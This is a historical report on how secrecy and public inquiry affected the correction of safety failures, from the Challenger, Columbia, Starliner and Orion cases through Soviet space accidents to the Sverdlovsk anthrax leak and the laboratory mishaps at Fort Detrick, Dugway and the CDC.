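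This account explains the years before 1986 better than the night before Challenger's launch. By then Thiokol's engineers no longer thought the risk was normal, and their managers overruled them. Boisjoly continued to believe that the managers had acted unethically. Engineers normally had to show that a shuttle was safe to fly, but that night the managers made them show that it was unsafe. Sidney Drell's panel objected to a similar burden of proof in reviews of nuclear weapons.

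### A secret flight by a public agency

In December 1988, the shuttle Atlantis carried a secret military payload on STS-27, the second flight after the Challenger disaster. NASA used its usual staff and shuttle fleet, so the mission comes close to a test of what secrecy changes within a single program.

About 85 seconds after liftoff, debris struck the tiles that protected the shuttle's underside from the heat of re-entry. Ground cameras recorded the strike, and the next day Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the tiles with a camera on the robot arm. Robert Gibson, the commander, reported that the shuttle looked as if it had taken a shotgun blast. According to AmericaSpace's *‘Dying All Tensed-Up’* (2018), the crew had to encrypt their pictures, which made transmission slow and the images poor, and controllers concluded that the damage was not significant. Gibson later recalled that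 he had expected to die.

After Atlantis landed, inspectors counted 707 damaged spots, 298 of them more than an inch across. It was the worst damage of any mission up to then. One tile had come off, but a thick aluminum plate happened to cover an antenna there and absorbed the heat. Gibson told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that without the plate, the shuttle might have burned through.

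So secrecy probably made Mission Control's judgment worse while the shuttle was in orbit. If the damage had been more serious, better pictures might not have saved the crew, who could not repair tiles. But controllers could at least have looked for a gentler way to re-enter.

NASA was more open once the shuttle was back. The day after landing, a spokeswoman told reporters that as many as 175 tiles needed replacing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shuttle’s Tiles Take Beating but No Delay in Next Mission Is Seen*. She also said the astronauts had concluded in orbit that the tiles would not cause problems, which is hard to reconcile with Gibson's recollection.

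That week NASA appointed a review team and brought in the main contractors. NASA's *STS-27R OV-104 Orbiter TPS Damage Review Team Summary Report* (1989) identifies insulation on the nose of the right booster as the most probable source of the debris. Workers had left this insulation unpainted for 45 days, three times as long as usual, in a building without humidity control. Tests showed that a week of damp air could weaken it by 30–40%. NASA had already switched to a stronger material for the next flight.

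The team's recommendations went well beyond the booster. It asked for better cameras, a permanent group to track debris damage, and a search for ways to eliminate debris from every part of the vehicle. It found "a general lack of awareness" of how easily debris could damage tiles, so it wanted NASA to show employees photographs, videotape and samples. The team also briefed NASA's head. The lesson about debris therefore spread widely, at least for a while. The summary volume contains nothing about the encrypted pictures or why Mission Control had misread the damage, so NASA may have learned less about that mistake.

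### Foam strikes and the loss of Columbia

Foam insulated the shuttle's external fuel tank. The original specifications prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the shuttle, whose tiles were so soft that a thumbnail could mark them. On the first flight, in April 1981, debris damaged the shuttle so badly that workers had to replace more than 300 tiles. Foam still came off on most flights, but the shuttles kept landing safely, and managers gradually came to regard the damage as a maintenance issue. They called strikes "in-family" if they resembled earlier ones, even though every strike violated the specifications.

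Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge near the point where the tank attached to the front of the shuttle. The ramp lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with adequate pictures, or about 10%. NASA had overlooked two of these losses until the accident board asked it to check.

In October 2002 a piece of foam from the ramp on the shuttle's fuel tank struck one of the boosters. Managers asked the tank's engineers to find the cause but let the deadline slip until after the next two flights. At a readiness review that month, the tank's manager argued that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the ramp would not shed foam on the next flight, but its calculation left out three of the known losses. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought managers were also reluctant to delay a flight because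 they had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station by February 2004.

Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003, and about 82 seconds later foam from the ramp hit its left wing at roughly 500 miles per hour. No ground camera had a clear view of the impact. One lost track of the shuttle, another was out of focus, and a third showed only the top of the wing. The 1989 review recommended better cameras, but NASA had since cut its camera teams.

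After debris hit Columbia, engineers at several centers began studying the strike without waiting for orders. Boeing's analysts estimated the damage with a model called Crater, which earlier engineers had tested on debris of up to three cubic inches. The piece that hit Columbia was about 400 times larger. Crater had overestimated the damage from small pieces, so people trusted its estimates to err on the high side, but nobody knew how it would perform for a piece this large.

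The engineers therefore wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. NASA staff made three separate requests, and managers pursued none of them. They cancelled one and apologized to the Defense Department because it had not come through "proper channels". They also asked the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the pictures without telling them how, although only the pictures could have shown whether the damage was serious.

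Military secrecy does not explain the refusals, because Wayne Hale, the manager who received the first request, held a top secret clearance and knew how to ask for such pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, had repeatedly described foam as a maintenance issue. She was also due to manage the next launch, which a serious finding would have delayed. When she asked whether anyone had anything to add, the engineers stayed silent, as Thiokol's engineers had in 1986.

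Columbia broke up during re-entry on February 1, and its seven astronauts died. That July, investigators fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel and knocked a hole in it about 16 inches across. NASA had never done this test in 22 years of foam strikes. Managers had also assumed that they could do nothing for a damaged shuttle, but the investigators worked out a rescue and repair plan that might have brought the crew home.

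In 1988, Mission Control asked the crew of a secret shuttle flight to look for damage. By the public flight of 2003, shuttle managers had forgotten the lesson of that flight, though it was available to the program's staff, and they did not try to get pictures.

### Why the reforms wore off

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that the institutional causes of the Challenger accident "have not been fixed". NASA made many changes after 1986, but later managers undid some of them. Under pressure from the White House and Congress to save money, NASA cut its safety staff and gave more of the work to contractors. At least one person held three safety jobs at the same time. Safety staff depended on the program they were supposed to check. They attended the meetings about possible damage to Columbia's wing but only listened and agreed.

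The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered these management practices "as much a cause of the accident as the foam". Its comparison of the two disasters closely follows Vaughan's theory, but Vaughan worked for the board and helped write that part, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The evidence for both explanations comes from accidents, and few people have studied the flaws NASA fixed as thoroughly as they have studied the accidents. The board mentions several such fixes, in which engineers found faulty wiring or cracked parts that could plainly destroy a shuttle and NASA stopped flying, sometimes for months.

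Public inquiries did lead NASA to correct the physical faults. No booster joint failed again after the redesign. After the Columbia accident, NASA replaced the foam ramps with electric heaters. The first known loss of foam from a ramp had happened 22 years earlier. When shuttles returned to flight in July 2005, new cameras showed a large piece of foam coming off a different part of the tank, and NASA grounded the fleet for another year. Crews inspected their heat shields in orbit on all 22 flights after the Columbia accident, and every flight landed safely.

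The inquiries had less lasting influence on budgets and schedules. Public attention was strongest after a crew died and faded as the shuttles flew safely. Politicians called for reform after Challenger, but they or their successors later demanded savings. Outside experts kept warning NASA but had no power to stop a launch. The advisory panel that Congress created after Apollo 1 told NASA in 1985 to stop treating the shuttle as routine, and another team repeated the warning in 1999. After Columbia, the accident board therefore wanted engineers to have the power to refuse waivers, as in the Navy's submarine program.

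### Starliner and the Orion heat shield

In June 2024 Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew to the International Space Station on the first crewed flight of Starliner, a capsule Boeing built under contract to NASA. Some of its thrusters failed on the way. NASA brought the capsule back empty that September. The astronauts had expected to stay a week or two, but they returned in March 2025 in another company's spacecraft.

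Investigators completed a report that November, according to Space & Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation*. NASA published it on February 19, 2026, and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Starliner Mishap Labeled One of Worst NASA Disasters* (2026) notes that Challenger and Columbia are in the same category, although the category also covers costly failures in which nobody dies. NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman released his letter to staff about the findings, and NASASpaceflight (2026) reported that the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel would brief Congress within a week.

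NASA was much more forthcoming about Starliner than it had been about Phillips's review. It publicly criticized both its contractor and itself, and Isaacman acknowledged that NASA had accepted Starliner and launched people in it. But NASA didn't release the report until about 20 months after the flight, and the public version was redacted. Smithsonian Magazine reported that investigators were still working on the technical causes, so the capsule was not necessarily fixed by the time the report came out. NASA had already decided that the next Starliner would carry only cargo.

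Orion is the capsule NASA uses for flights around the Moon. It returned from its first lunar flight, the uncrewed Artemis I, in December 2022 with cracks in its heat shield and pieces of charred material missing. NASA acknowledged the damage but had not yet explained the cause when its inspector general published detailed photographs in May 2024.

That explanation came in December 2024. Artemis I had dipped into the atmosphere, risen again and descended. Ground tests showed that gas had built up inside the heat shield during this maneuver and fractured it, as Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals* recounts. NASA kept the shield it had already built for Artemis II, the first crewed flight, but changed the re-entry path to reduce the gas buildup. It planned to use a more permeable material on later capsules.

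Critics thought this resembled the shuttle decisions, because NASA was again flying people in a spacecraft with a known flaw. Charles Camarda, an astronaut on the first shuttle flight after Columbia, argued publicly that engineers did not understand the cracking well enough. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* stressed that the shield had no backup.

Artemis II splashed down safely on April 10, 2026, after carrying its crew around the Moon. In its first inspections, NASA found that much less material had broken off the heat shield than on Artemis I, and that the shield had behaved as the ground tests predicted. These findings are better evidence about the risk than the safe landing, because a shield with a 1 in 20 chance of failing would still bring the crew home 95% of the time. Shuttle engineers had no comparable test of foam striking a wing before they accepted the risk to Columbia.

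## The Soviet crewed space program

The Soviet Union put the first person into space in April 1961 but told the public very little about how. It hid its failures, did not announce launches in advance, and kept secret the name of Sergei Korolev, who led the design of its spacecraft, until he died in 1966. Siddiqi's *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), a history published by NASA, describes how Soviet censors blocked honest accounts of the program until about 1988. Much of the detail comes from participants who published later, such as the engineer Boris Chertok, whose memoirs NASA issued in English as *Rockets and People* (2011). Participants still contradict one another, sometimes on basic facts.

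To preserve secrecy, engineers fitted uncrewed test capsules with explosives in case they came down on foreign soil. In December 1960 one such capsule was going to overshoot Soviet territory, and the charge destroyed it along with the two dogs inside. The press announced that the capsule had burned up.

### The launch pad explosion of October 1960

On October 24, 1960, an R-16 missile exploded on its pad at Tyuratam, the launch site in Kazakhstan now called Baikonur. Mikhail Yangel, a rival of Korolev, had designed the R-16 as a weapon, but several of the organizations that built it also worked on the first crewed spacecraft. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the country's strategic missiles, oversaw testing for both projects. Smithsonian's *The Nedelin Disaster* reports Chertok's account that engineers had planned the first launch for July 1961 and that Nedelin moved it up to mark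 the anniversary of the revolution on November 7.

RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reports that on October 23 crews filled the missile with propellants that ignite on contact with each other. The missile leaked, and no one had written a procedure for draining it. A faulty control panel then burst the wrong seals between the tanks and the engines, so the missile could stay fueled for only two days. General Konstantin Gerchik, who ran the site, later said his team had proposed removing the fuel but his superiors had refused.

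Technicians repaired and tested a fueled missile, doing several jobs at once. One device switched on the missile's systems in sequence, and someone had left it at its post-launch setting. Before the bunker crew noticed, technicians had connected the batteries and opened the seals in the second stage. When the crew turned the device back to zero, it passed through the setting that started the second-stage engine, and the engine's flame burned into the full tank below.

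The safety rules already required everyone without an essential job to leave before fueling, but about 250 people were still near the missile. Nedelin was sitting 15 to 20 meters away, and the officers responsible for enforcing the rules worked for him. The explosion killed him, while Yangel survived because he had gone to smoke a cigarette. The official count was 92 dead, but Siddiqi gives 126 and notes estimates as high as 165.

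Secrecy made the emergency worse. Officials at first refused to tell the local hospital which chemical had poisoned its patients, because the propellant was secret. By one account, guards at the pad had also turned away an engineer who was carrying the only available diagram of the missile's wiring.

The inquiry was quick and fairly candid. According to RussianSpaceWeb, Leonid Brezhnev, the future Soviet leader, arrived with a commission the next morning, although Siddiqi names Yangel as its head. The commission blamed overconfident managers and a control system that allowed the engine to start during preparations. It recommended more tests of that system, a review of the order of operations, and better safety measures. Brezhnev said the commission would punish no one, because the guilty had already been punished. A second R-16 flew on February 2, 1961, according to *Nedelin catastrophe*.

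It was easier to correct the order of operations with new rules than to make a marshal obey them. The inquiry also did not end fatal accidents at the site. Exactly three years later, a fire fed by leaking oxygen in a missile silo there killed seven men.

Soviet newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and officials told the families of other victims to give the same explanation. An Italian news agency reported the explosion that December, but the Soviet press did not admit it until 1989. The cover story probably did not slow the repairs much, since the engineers making them knew the truth.

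### A fire in a training chamber

Valentin Bondarenko was the youngest of the first twenty cosmonaut trainees. On March 23, 1961, he was near the end of a long isolation test in a chamber filled with oxygen-rich air at low pressure. He used alcohol-soaked cotton to wipe his skin where medical sensors had been, then tossed it aside. It landed on a hot plate and caught fire, and the fire spread to his clothes. The staff could not open the door until they had equalized the pressure. He died within a day, at 24, and the Soviet public learned of his death only in 1986.

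Some writers have suggested that the Apollo 1 crew might have lived if the Soviet Union had disclosed this accident. James Webb, NASA's administrator, raised a broader question before Americans knew about Bondarenko. According to *The Partnership*, NASA's history of the first joint flight, he asked after a cosmonaut died in April 1967 whether full cooperation could have saved the lives both countries had lost.

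Disclosing Bondarenko's death probably would not have made much difference, because NASA already had its own research on oxygen fires. Two fires in American spaceflight simulations injured several people in 1962. In 1965 a fire in an oxygen-enriched Navy diving chamber in Washington killed two divers. Engineers at the company that built the Apollo spacecraft had objected to pure oxygen, and NASA had overruled them.

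Since NASA's managers believed that nothing in the Apollo cabin could start a fire, they could easily have dismissed an accident with a hot plate as irrelevant. The door might have been a more useful lesson, because pressure trapped Bondarenko as it later trapped the Apollo crew. His death might also have attracted more attention at NASA than the deaths of divers did.

### Soyuz 1

The Soyuz spacecraft was supposed to put the Soviet Union back in the lead after a two-year gap in its crewed flights. Engineers attempted three uncrewed test flights, and all went badly. In November 1966 the first spacecraft could not orient itself for re-entry and was blown up. The second rocket exploded on the pad in December. The third capsule came back in February 1967 with a hole in its heat shield and sank in a lake.

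*Fifty years later*, Siddiqi's article in The Space Review, describes how the program decided to put a crew on the next flight anyway. Most of the designers consulted were in favor. Ivan Prudnikov, a department chief in the design bureau, objected that engineers had not tested the improved heat shield enough. Two generals also objected at different stages, but the majority outvoted all three. Brezhnev and other leaders wanted a success around May Day, in the revolution's fiftieth anniversary year. Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of the cosmonauts, told Polish radio that haste had killed the Apollo crew and that the Soviets were in no hurry. On April 15 he wrote in his diary that he lacked confidence in the flight but did not have strong enough grounds to oppose it.

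Vladimir Komarov took off alone on April 23, 1967. Three more cosmonauts were to follow in a second Soyuz the next day and dock with him. One of his solar panels failed to open, and two of the systems for orienting the spacecraft did not work. Controllers cancelled the second launch and brought him back early.

Vladimir Komarov died on Soyuz 1 because the capsule's main parachute failed to come out. It was packed tightly in a cylindrical container inside the capsule. When the lid came off high in the atmosphere, the pressure in the container dropped while the cabin around it stayed at sea-level pressure. The cabin air pushed the container's walls inward and jammed the parachute. The small parachute meant to pull it out was not strong enough, and the backup parachute tangled with the small one. The capsule hit the ground at 40 meters per second, about 90 miles per hour.

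None of the uncrewed flights had revealed the flaw. The first capsule never landed, and the second was never launched. The hole in the third let air escape from the cabin, so no pressure difference squeezed the container. Four drop tests also did not expose the flaw. The first capsule had apparently been destroyed to keep it from landing abroad, so secrecy may have deprived the engineers of their best chance to find the problem before a person flew.

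A commission investigating the landing, led by the head of an aviation research institute, identified the probable cause by June 20. Engineers made the parachute container conical and larger, polished its inner walls, and added a separate way to release the small parachute. They also began photographing how workers packed the parachutes. The Soviets flew six more uncrewed Soyuz spacecraft before or alongside the next crewed one, which launched in October 1968. The secret program returned to crewed flight in 18 months, while NASA took almost 21 after Apollo 1.

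The inquiry may have missed part of the cause. The Space Review recounts Chertok's claim that factory workers baked the heat-resistant coating onto the capsules without covering the parachute containers, which left the containers' inside walls rough and sticky. Factory staff denied this when Chertok published it in the 1990s. Polishing the walls would have helped in either case, but without a public report, no outsider could ask why two explanations were circulating. The chief designer of the parachutes lost his job, although the factory explanation would have cleared him. Under either explanation, the second Soyuz had the same flaw, so the broken solar panel probably saved three lives.

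### The list of 203 faults

In a popular version of the story, managers suppressed a warning that could have saved Komarov. IFLScience traces this version to *Starman*, Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony's biography of Yuri Gagarin, the first man in space. Gagarin and senior technicians supposedly found 203 faults in the spacecraft and listed them in a ten-page memorandum, which Gagarin gave to KGB officer Venyamin Russayev, but no one in power would act on it.

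The account depends heavily on Russayev. Robert Krulwich, who spread it in an NPR blog post, later learned that the book's authors may never have met Russayev, according to Gizmodo. Live Science's *New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors* reports that historians consider the book's version grossly inaccurate. Siddiqi and a colleague used recordings of Komarov's conversations with the ground, which show him calm and working on the problems, not weeping or cursing the engineers. Air & Space's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* describes other accounts in which Gagarin and Komarov themselves pressed for a crewed flight.

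On April 14, nine days before launch, technical heads openly reported at least 101 anomalies in the two spacecraft to the commission in charge, according to The Space Review. The commission went ahead anyway. No one is known to have warned about the parachute, so fixing every fault on the list might not have saved Komarov. Heeding Prudnikov's objection could have saved him, even though it concerned the heat shield, because the parachute would probably have jammed first on another uncrewed flight with an intact shield.

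### Soyuz 11 and the questions from NASA

In June 1971 Georgi Dobrovolsky, Vladislav Volkov and Viktor Patsayev spent three weeks aboard the first space station. On June 30, as they began their return, twelve explosive charges separated their capsule from the rest of the spacecraft. The charges were supposed to fire in sequence but fired together, and the shock opened a valve at an altitude of 168 kilometers that was meant to let in outside air just before landing. The air loss killed all three men within about 30 seconds, and the capsule landed automatically.

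The Soyuz 11 crew had no pressure suits because three men in suits would not fit in the cabin. Air Force officers had reportedly asked for suits since the mid-1960s, and the designers had refused. The designers do not seem to have expected the cabin's pressure valve to fail, as it did on that flight, but they knew that a crew without suits depended entirely on an airtight cabin.

According to RussianSpaceWeb, the program had set up groups to investigate by July 3, and Chertok helped lead the one on the valve. Engineers redesigned the valve, made it quicker to close by hand, and weakened the charges. They removed one seat to make room for suits. After two uncrewed tests, the next crew flew in September 1973, 27 months after the accident.

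Outsiders had to rely on conflicting explanations. Time's *Triumph and Tragedy of Soyuz 11* repeated a London newspaper's claim that the cosmonauts had not sealed the hatch. Early Soviet statements used a word that could mean either a failed seal or a loss of airtightness. As late as June 1973, a senior cosmonaut told American reporters that the trouble had started in the hatch seals.

By then the two countries were preparing to dock an American and a Soviet spacecraft in orbit in 1975, and NASA wanted to know what had happened. In October 1973 Konstantin Bushuyev, the Soviet technical director, explained the failure to NASA's team in detail. According to *The Partnership*, he apparently had to persuade many people at home that the Americans needed to know. NASA's specialists in Houston found his account consistent with the pressure and thruster data he supplied.

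The redesigned Soyuz had carried a crew the month before NASA asked its questions, so the questions did not force the repair. They did force the Soviets to give an explanation that outside engineers could check, and that explanation cleared the crew of blame. The prospect of American scrutiny may also have made the Soviet engineers more thorough, but there is no direct evidence of this.

### Soyuz and the shuttle

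No Soyuz crew has died in flight since 1971. By December 2026, Soyuz had completed 156 crewed missions, including a few that carried people only one way and one that never got past the launch pad. A 157th mission was still in progress. CBS News' *NASA astronaut and 2 cosmonauts blast off for an 8-month stay* (2026) reported its launch in July.

| Spacecraft and period | Missions | Fatal missions | Rate |
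|---|---|---|---|
| Soyuz, 1967–2026 | 156 | 2 | 1 in 78 |
| Shuttle, 1981–2011 | 135 | 2 | 1 in 68 |
| Soyuz after Soyuz 11 | 146 | 0 | – |
| Shuttle between Challenger and Columbia | 87 | 0 | – |

Over their whole histories, Soyuz and the shuttle have had fatal accidents at almost the same rate per mission. The shuttle accidents killed more people, 14 against four, because the shuttle carried larger crews. Soyuz looks much safer only if the count starts right after its last fatal accident. A count that started right after Challenger would have made the shuttle look safer than it was for 17 years. Even with the shuttle's risk of 1 in 68, Soyuz would have had about an 11% chance of completing 146 missions without a death. Soyuz probably became safer than the shuttle, but the record does not prove it.

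The Soyuz rocket was not especially reliable. In 1975 a stage failed to separate properly, and the crew endured about 21 times the force of gravity on the way down. In 1983 the rocket caught fire on the pad, and an escape system pulled the capsule away about two seconds before the explosion. In 2018 a booster struck the rocket during launch, and the capsule again escaped. If the capsules had been unable to escape, all three crews would probably have died. Soyuz would then have had five fatal missions in 156, or 1 in 31, more than twice the shuttle's rate.

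The shuttle's crew could not escape while its boosters were burning. Its heat shield was also exposed beside a fuel tank that shed foam, whereas the Soyuz capsule sits near the top of its rocket, and another module covers its heat shield until re-entry. The capsule's simple shape also helps it survive malfunctions. In 1969 Soyuz 5 began re-entry with a module still attached and its heat shield facing the wrong way, but its cosmonaut, Boris Volynov, survived. The Soviet government kept this secret for decades. Similar separation failures happened in 2007 and 2008, and both crews survived.

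NASA built Apollo in public and also put a capsule and an escape system on top of the rocket, so secrecy was not the reason for the better design. Both fatal Soyuz accidents came in the first ten crewed missions. Every crew returned alive from the next 47, which ran through the end of 1987 under censorship, so it is not clear that ending censorship made Soyuz safer.

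## Biological weapons and biodefense laboratories

An accident in a biological program may leave no wreckage, and the first evidence may be a sick person in an ordinary hospital. The Soviet government hid its launch pad explosion by keeping witnesses quiet, but it could hide an anthrax leak even from the doctors who treated the victims, because anthrax also occurs naturally in sheep and cattle, and people sometimes catch it from them.

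### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In the spring of 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons but was secretly expanding its own program. The army ran a microbiology facility called Compound 19 in the south of the city.

The best-known explanation of the accident comes from Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet program who moved to the United States in 1992. According to his memoir, workers on one shift removed a clogged exhaust filter and left a note about it, but their supervisor did not record the removal in the logbook. The next shift checked the log, saw nothing unusual and started the equipment. Several hours passed before someone noticed the missing filter.

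Alibek did not work at Sverdlovsk and heard the story from colleagues. He placed the accident on a Friday, but the best evidence points to the following Monday. Infection Control Today's *TGen-NAU Study Generates Soviet Anthrax Pathogen Genome* credits the filter explanation partly to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who led an investigation in the city. But Meselson's team wrote in 1994 that the cause of the release was still unknown. The missing-filter explanation is plausible, but no public document confirms it.

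The army did not warn the civilian authorities. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, hospital officials were told only to prepare for an outbreak of some infectious disease. On April 11, nine days after the release, doctors confirmed that the disease was anthrax. By then at least 21 people had died.

Those nine days mattered because many victims were not yet ill. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) lists the dates on which most of the victims fell ill. At least 39 of the 66 who died had no symptoms until a week or more after the release. Antibiotics can prevent the disease if taken early enough, so a prompt warning could have saved many of them.

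Officials told residents that the anthrax came from contaminated meat. They burned uninspected meat at checkpoints, gave antibiotics to patients' households and vaccinated about 47,000 people. They also had fire brigades wash buildings and trees, which would do little to protect people from contaminated meat and suggests that someone suspected the anthrax had spread through the air. The KGB confiscated the hospital records.

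### How a map disproved the meat story

American intelligence agencies said from 1980 that the victims had inhaled spores from a military site, but independent scientists were less sure. In 1988 Soviet physicians presented a detailed account in the United States that described 96 cases and attributed them to an outbreak among livestock. Meselson and several colleagues found the account plausible, though they wanted to see more evidence. They were capable outside reviewers, but the Soviets whose account they were checking had chosen what to show them.

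Two pathologists in the city, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept the KGB from obtaining their notes and tissue from 42 autopsies. When they published their findings, Meselson (1993) reported in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* that the victims had inhaled the spores. This ruled out meat as the main cause but did not show where the spores had come from.

Meselson's team visited the city in 1992 and 1993 to find the source. They started with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate families. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews with relatives and survivors to learn where each patient had been in early April 1979. The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients, some of whom had survived. Sixty of them had lived, worked or attended army classes in a strip about four kilometers long, running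 from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away.

Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip helped to date the release, because they had attended army reserve training at a base next to Compound 19. Their course began on Monday, April 2, and the first known victim fell ill on April 4. Airport records showed that between those dates, the wind blew along the strip only on that Monday. For the rest of April, fewer than 2% of readings had the wind in that direction. Contaminated meat would not explain why people fell ill along the path of one day's wind.

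A Russian official objected that a release from Compound 19 should have caused far more cases close to the site than farther away. Meselson and colleagues answered that a cloud widens as it thins, so it reaches more people at lower doses. They calculated that the dose at the center of the cloud fell by a factor of 40 between 0.3 and 3 kilometers downwind, but the total dose across its width fell by a factor of only four.

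### Corrections inside the Soviet program

Little is known about what the army fixed. According to Alibek, Soviet leaders decided to move production to Stepnogorsk, a remote town in Kazakhstan. That put fewer civilians at risk, but it would not have stopped another shift from failing to record a missing filter in the logbook. Meselson's team had heard of no human anthrax cases in the region after 1979, which is weak evidence that the facility did not repeat the error.

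In May 1992, Boris Yeltsin, then president of Russia, was quoted as saying that the KGB had admitted a military cause. He had been the Communist Party's chief official in the region during the outbreak. The head of his disarmament committee soon cast doubt on this admission. When the 1994 study came out, American scientists suspected that Compound 19 was still operating, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. The Russian government has never published an inquiry, so outsiders cannot measure the correction lag.

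### Laboratory infections at Fort Detrick

The United States ran a biological weapons program from 1943 to 1969. Its main laboratory was at Camp Detrick, later renamed Fort Detrick, in Frederick, Maryland. The work was classified, and the staff often caught the diseases they studied. By the Army's count, 456 people there were infected at work and three died.

Arnold Wedum, a physician who directed safety at Detrick, treated these infections as a research problem. Because most had followed no accident that anyone could remember, his group examined routine laboratory tasks, measured which ones released microbes into the air, and designed equipment and cabinets to contain them. The medical staff tracked illnesses closely enough to show whether the changes worked.

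Detrick's total looks alarming partly because Detrick kept count of its infections. Civilian laboratories had the same problem but knew less about it. In a 1951 survey, the microbiologists Edward Sulkin and Robert Pike collected 1,342 laboratory infections, of which only about a third had appeared in the scientific literature. About one in six followed a known accident. The cases were not classified, but laboratories had little to gain by publishing them.

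Wedum published many of his group's methods in open journals from the early 1950s. He also exchanged information with other secret sites. The American Biological Safety Association traces its origin to a meeting at Camp Detrick in 1955, when staff from the Army's three main biological warfare laboratories discussed the hazards they shared. The early conferences required security clearances. From 1957 the organizers added unclassified sessions, and by the mid-1960s they were inviting civilian agencies, universities, hospitals and companies. At one conference, a speaker reviewed two volumes of Detrick's design criteria, written for architects and managers as well as scientists, and Wedum offered four indicators for judging how dangerous a microbe was to handle. The first was the number of laboratory infections it had already caused.

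A secret weapons program founded much of biosafety, the discipline that now protects staff in public laboratories. It could do this because Wedum's methods worked equally well for vaccines and weapons, so the Army could publish them without revealing what it was building. The staff were also the likely victims of any accident, which gave them good reason to report a fever. The nuclear weapons plants could also have shared more than they did, since a safe shape for a tank reveals little about a bomb.

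Detrick was less open about its three deaths. Two were from anthrax, in 1951 and 1958, and the Army did not publicly acknowledge the deaths until 1975. Vogel's University of Minnesota dissertation on Detrick also examines how prominent microbiologists who secretly advised the program disciplined dissent within their profession. Colleagues could learn how to avoid an infection much more easily than they could question whether the work should continue.

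### Dead sheep near Dugway

Wedum's group protected people inside the laboratories, but the Army also tested weapons outdoors, many of them at Dugway Proving Ground in the Utah desert. On March 13, 1968, a jet there sprayed a nerve agent, a chemical weapon rather than a biological one, and some of it drifted beyond the range. The next day sheep began to die in Skull Valley, roughly 30 miles away, and about 6,000 died or had to be killed.

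Ranchers and local veterinarians noticed the problem at once, but they did not know about the test. The Army at first denied responsibility. Eight days after the test, the office of Senator Frank Moss of Utah released a Pentagon document confirming that it had taken place. Federal health scientists then matched a chemical from the valley with a sample from Dugway. The Army paid the ranchers about $377,000 without admitting fault. A 1970 report by its own researchers linked the agent to the deaths, but it did not become public until 1998.

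The disclosure of the sheep deaths led to a television documentary and hearings in Congress. In November 1969 Congress restricted open-air tests of lethal chemical and biological weapons, requiring a health review and advance notice to legislators. That month President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. The sheep deaths were one reason, but his advisers also doubted that germ weapons were militarily useful, and a leak of nerve agent on Okinawa that July had embarrassed the government. Still, the Army had tested in the open for years without such restrictions, and Congress imposed them 20 months after the public learned of an accident.

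### The 2014 accidents at the CDC

After 1969 the American government kept studying dangerous pathogens to defend against them. It now regulates the most dangerous as "select agents". Most of this work is unclassified. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is one of the main regulators and also runs laboratories.

In June 2014 a CDC laboratory in Atlanta prepared anthrax for use in less protected laboratories and wrongly concluded that it was dead. About a week later, a scientist noticed bacteria growing on plates left in an incubator longer than planned. The CDC announced the accident within days and said that as many as 75 employees might have been exposed, though none fell ill. After investigating, it blamed the lack of a written plan reviewed by senior scientists and the use of a procedure that nobody had shown to be reliable. The same laboratory had mistakenly sent out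 live anthrax in 2006, so the CDC had failed to correct the problem for eight years.

The investigation exposed a second accident. Earlier in 2014, a CDC influenza laboratory had contaminated a fairly harmless virus with a deadly bird flu and sent it to the Department of Agriculture. Scientists there worked out what had happened after their chickens died and told the CDC laboratory in May. The laboratory's staff did not tell the CDC's leaders for more than six weeks, even though the leaders, like the people kept uninformed at Malmstrom, had every right to know.

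The CDC closed both laboratories, temporarily stopped sending samples out of its high-containment laboratories and later appointed a senior official for laboratory safety. In December 2014 another CDC laboratory mixed up samples and possibly exposed a technician to Ebola. In early 2015, outside advisers told the agency that its leaders' commitment to safety had been inconsistent.

### Dugway's live anthrax shipments

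The CDC's findings on anthrax, published in July 2014, should have prompted other laboratories to check their own methods, but Dugway kept shipping live anthrax for about nine more months.

Dugway produced killed anthrax for companies and agencies that were developing detectors and tests. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland grew live bacteria from one of these samples and told the CDC. The Pentagon then tested Dugway's remaining stock and found live spores in 17 of 33 batches. Congress's auditors at the GAO later reported that Dugway had sent live anthrax to almost 200 laboratories over 12 years. About 30 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and nobody became ill.

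A Pentagon review found no single root cause. The military's laboratories used different methods, had not properly validated them, and afterward tested too little of each batch to detect a few live spores. If a batch contains ten live spores and a laboratory tests 5% of it, the chance of missing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

An Army investigation was more critical of Dugway's management. It described complacency, faulted a former commander for playing down earlier incidents, and named twelve people the Army should consider disciplining. According to USA Today, regulators had already cited Dugway in 2007 for failing to kill anthrax before sending it out. If so, the correction lag was at least eight years, about the same as at the CDC.

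Classification played no part in this. The recipients were outsiders who could have tested the samples, but they had little reason to doubt the certificate with each shipment stating that the contents were dead. The Navy had relied on certificates for its submarine steel in the same way, though Dugway's staff, unlike those who certified the steel, seem to have believed their certificates were accurate.

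In 2016, the GAO found eleven incidents in which laboratories had failed to kill a dangerous pathogen completely, in addition to the ten that regulators had counted since 2003. The program had no standard definition of these failures, so laboratories reported them under different headings, and nobody could tell how common they were.

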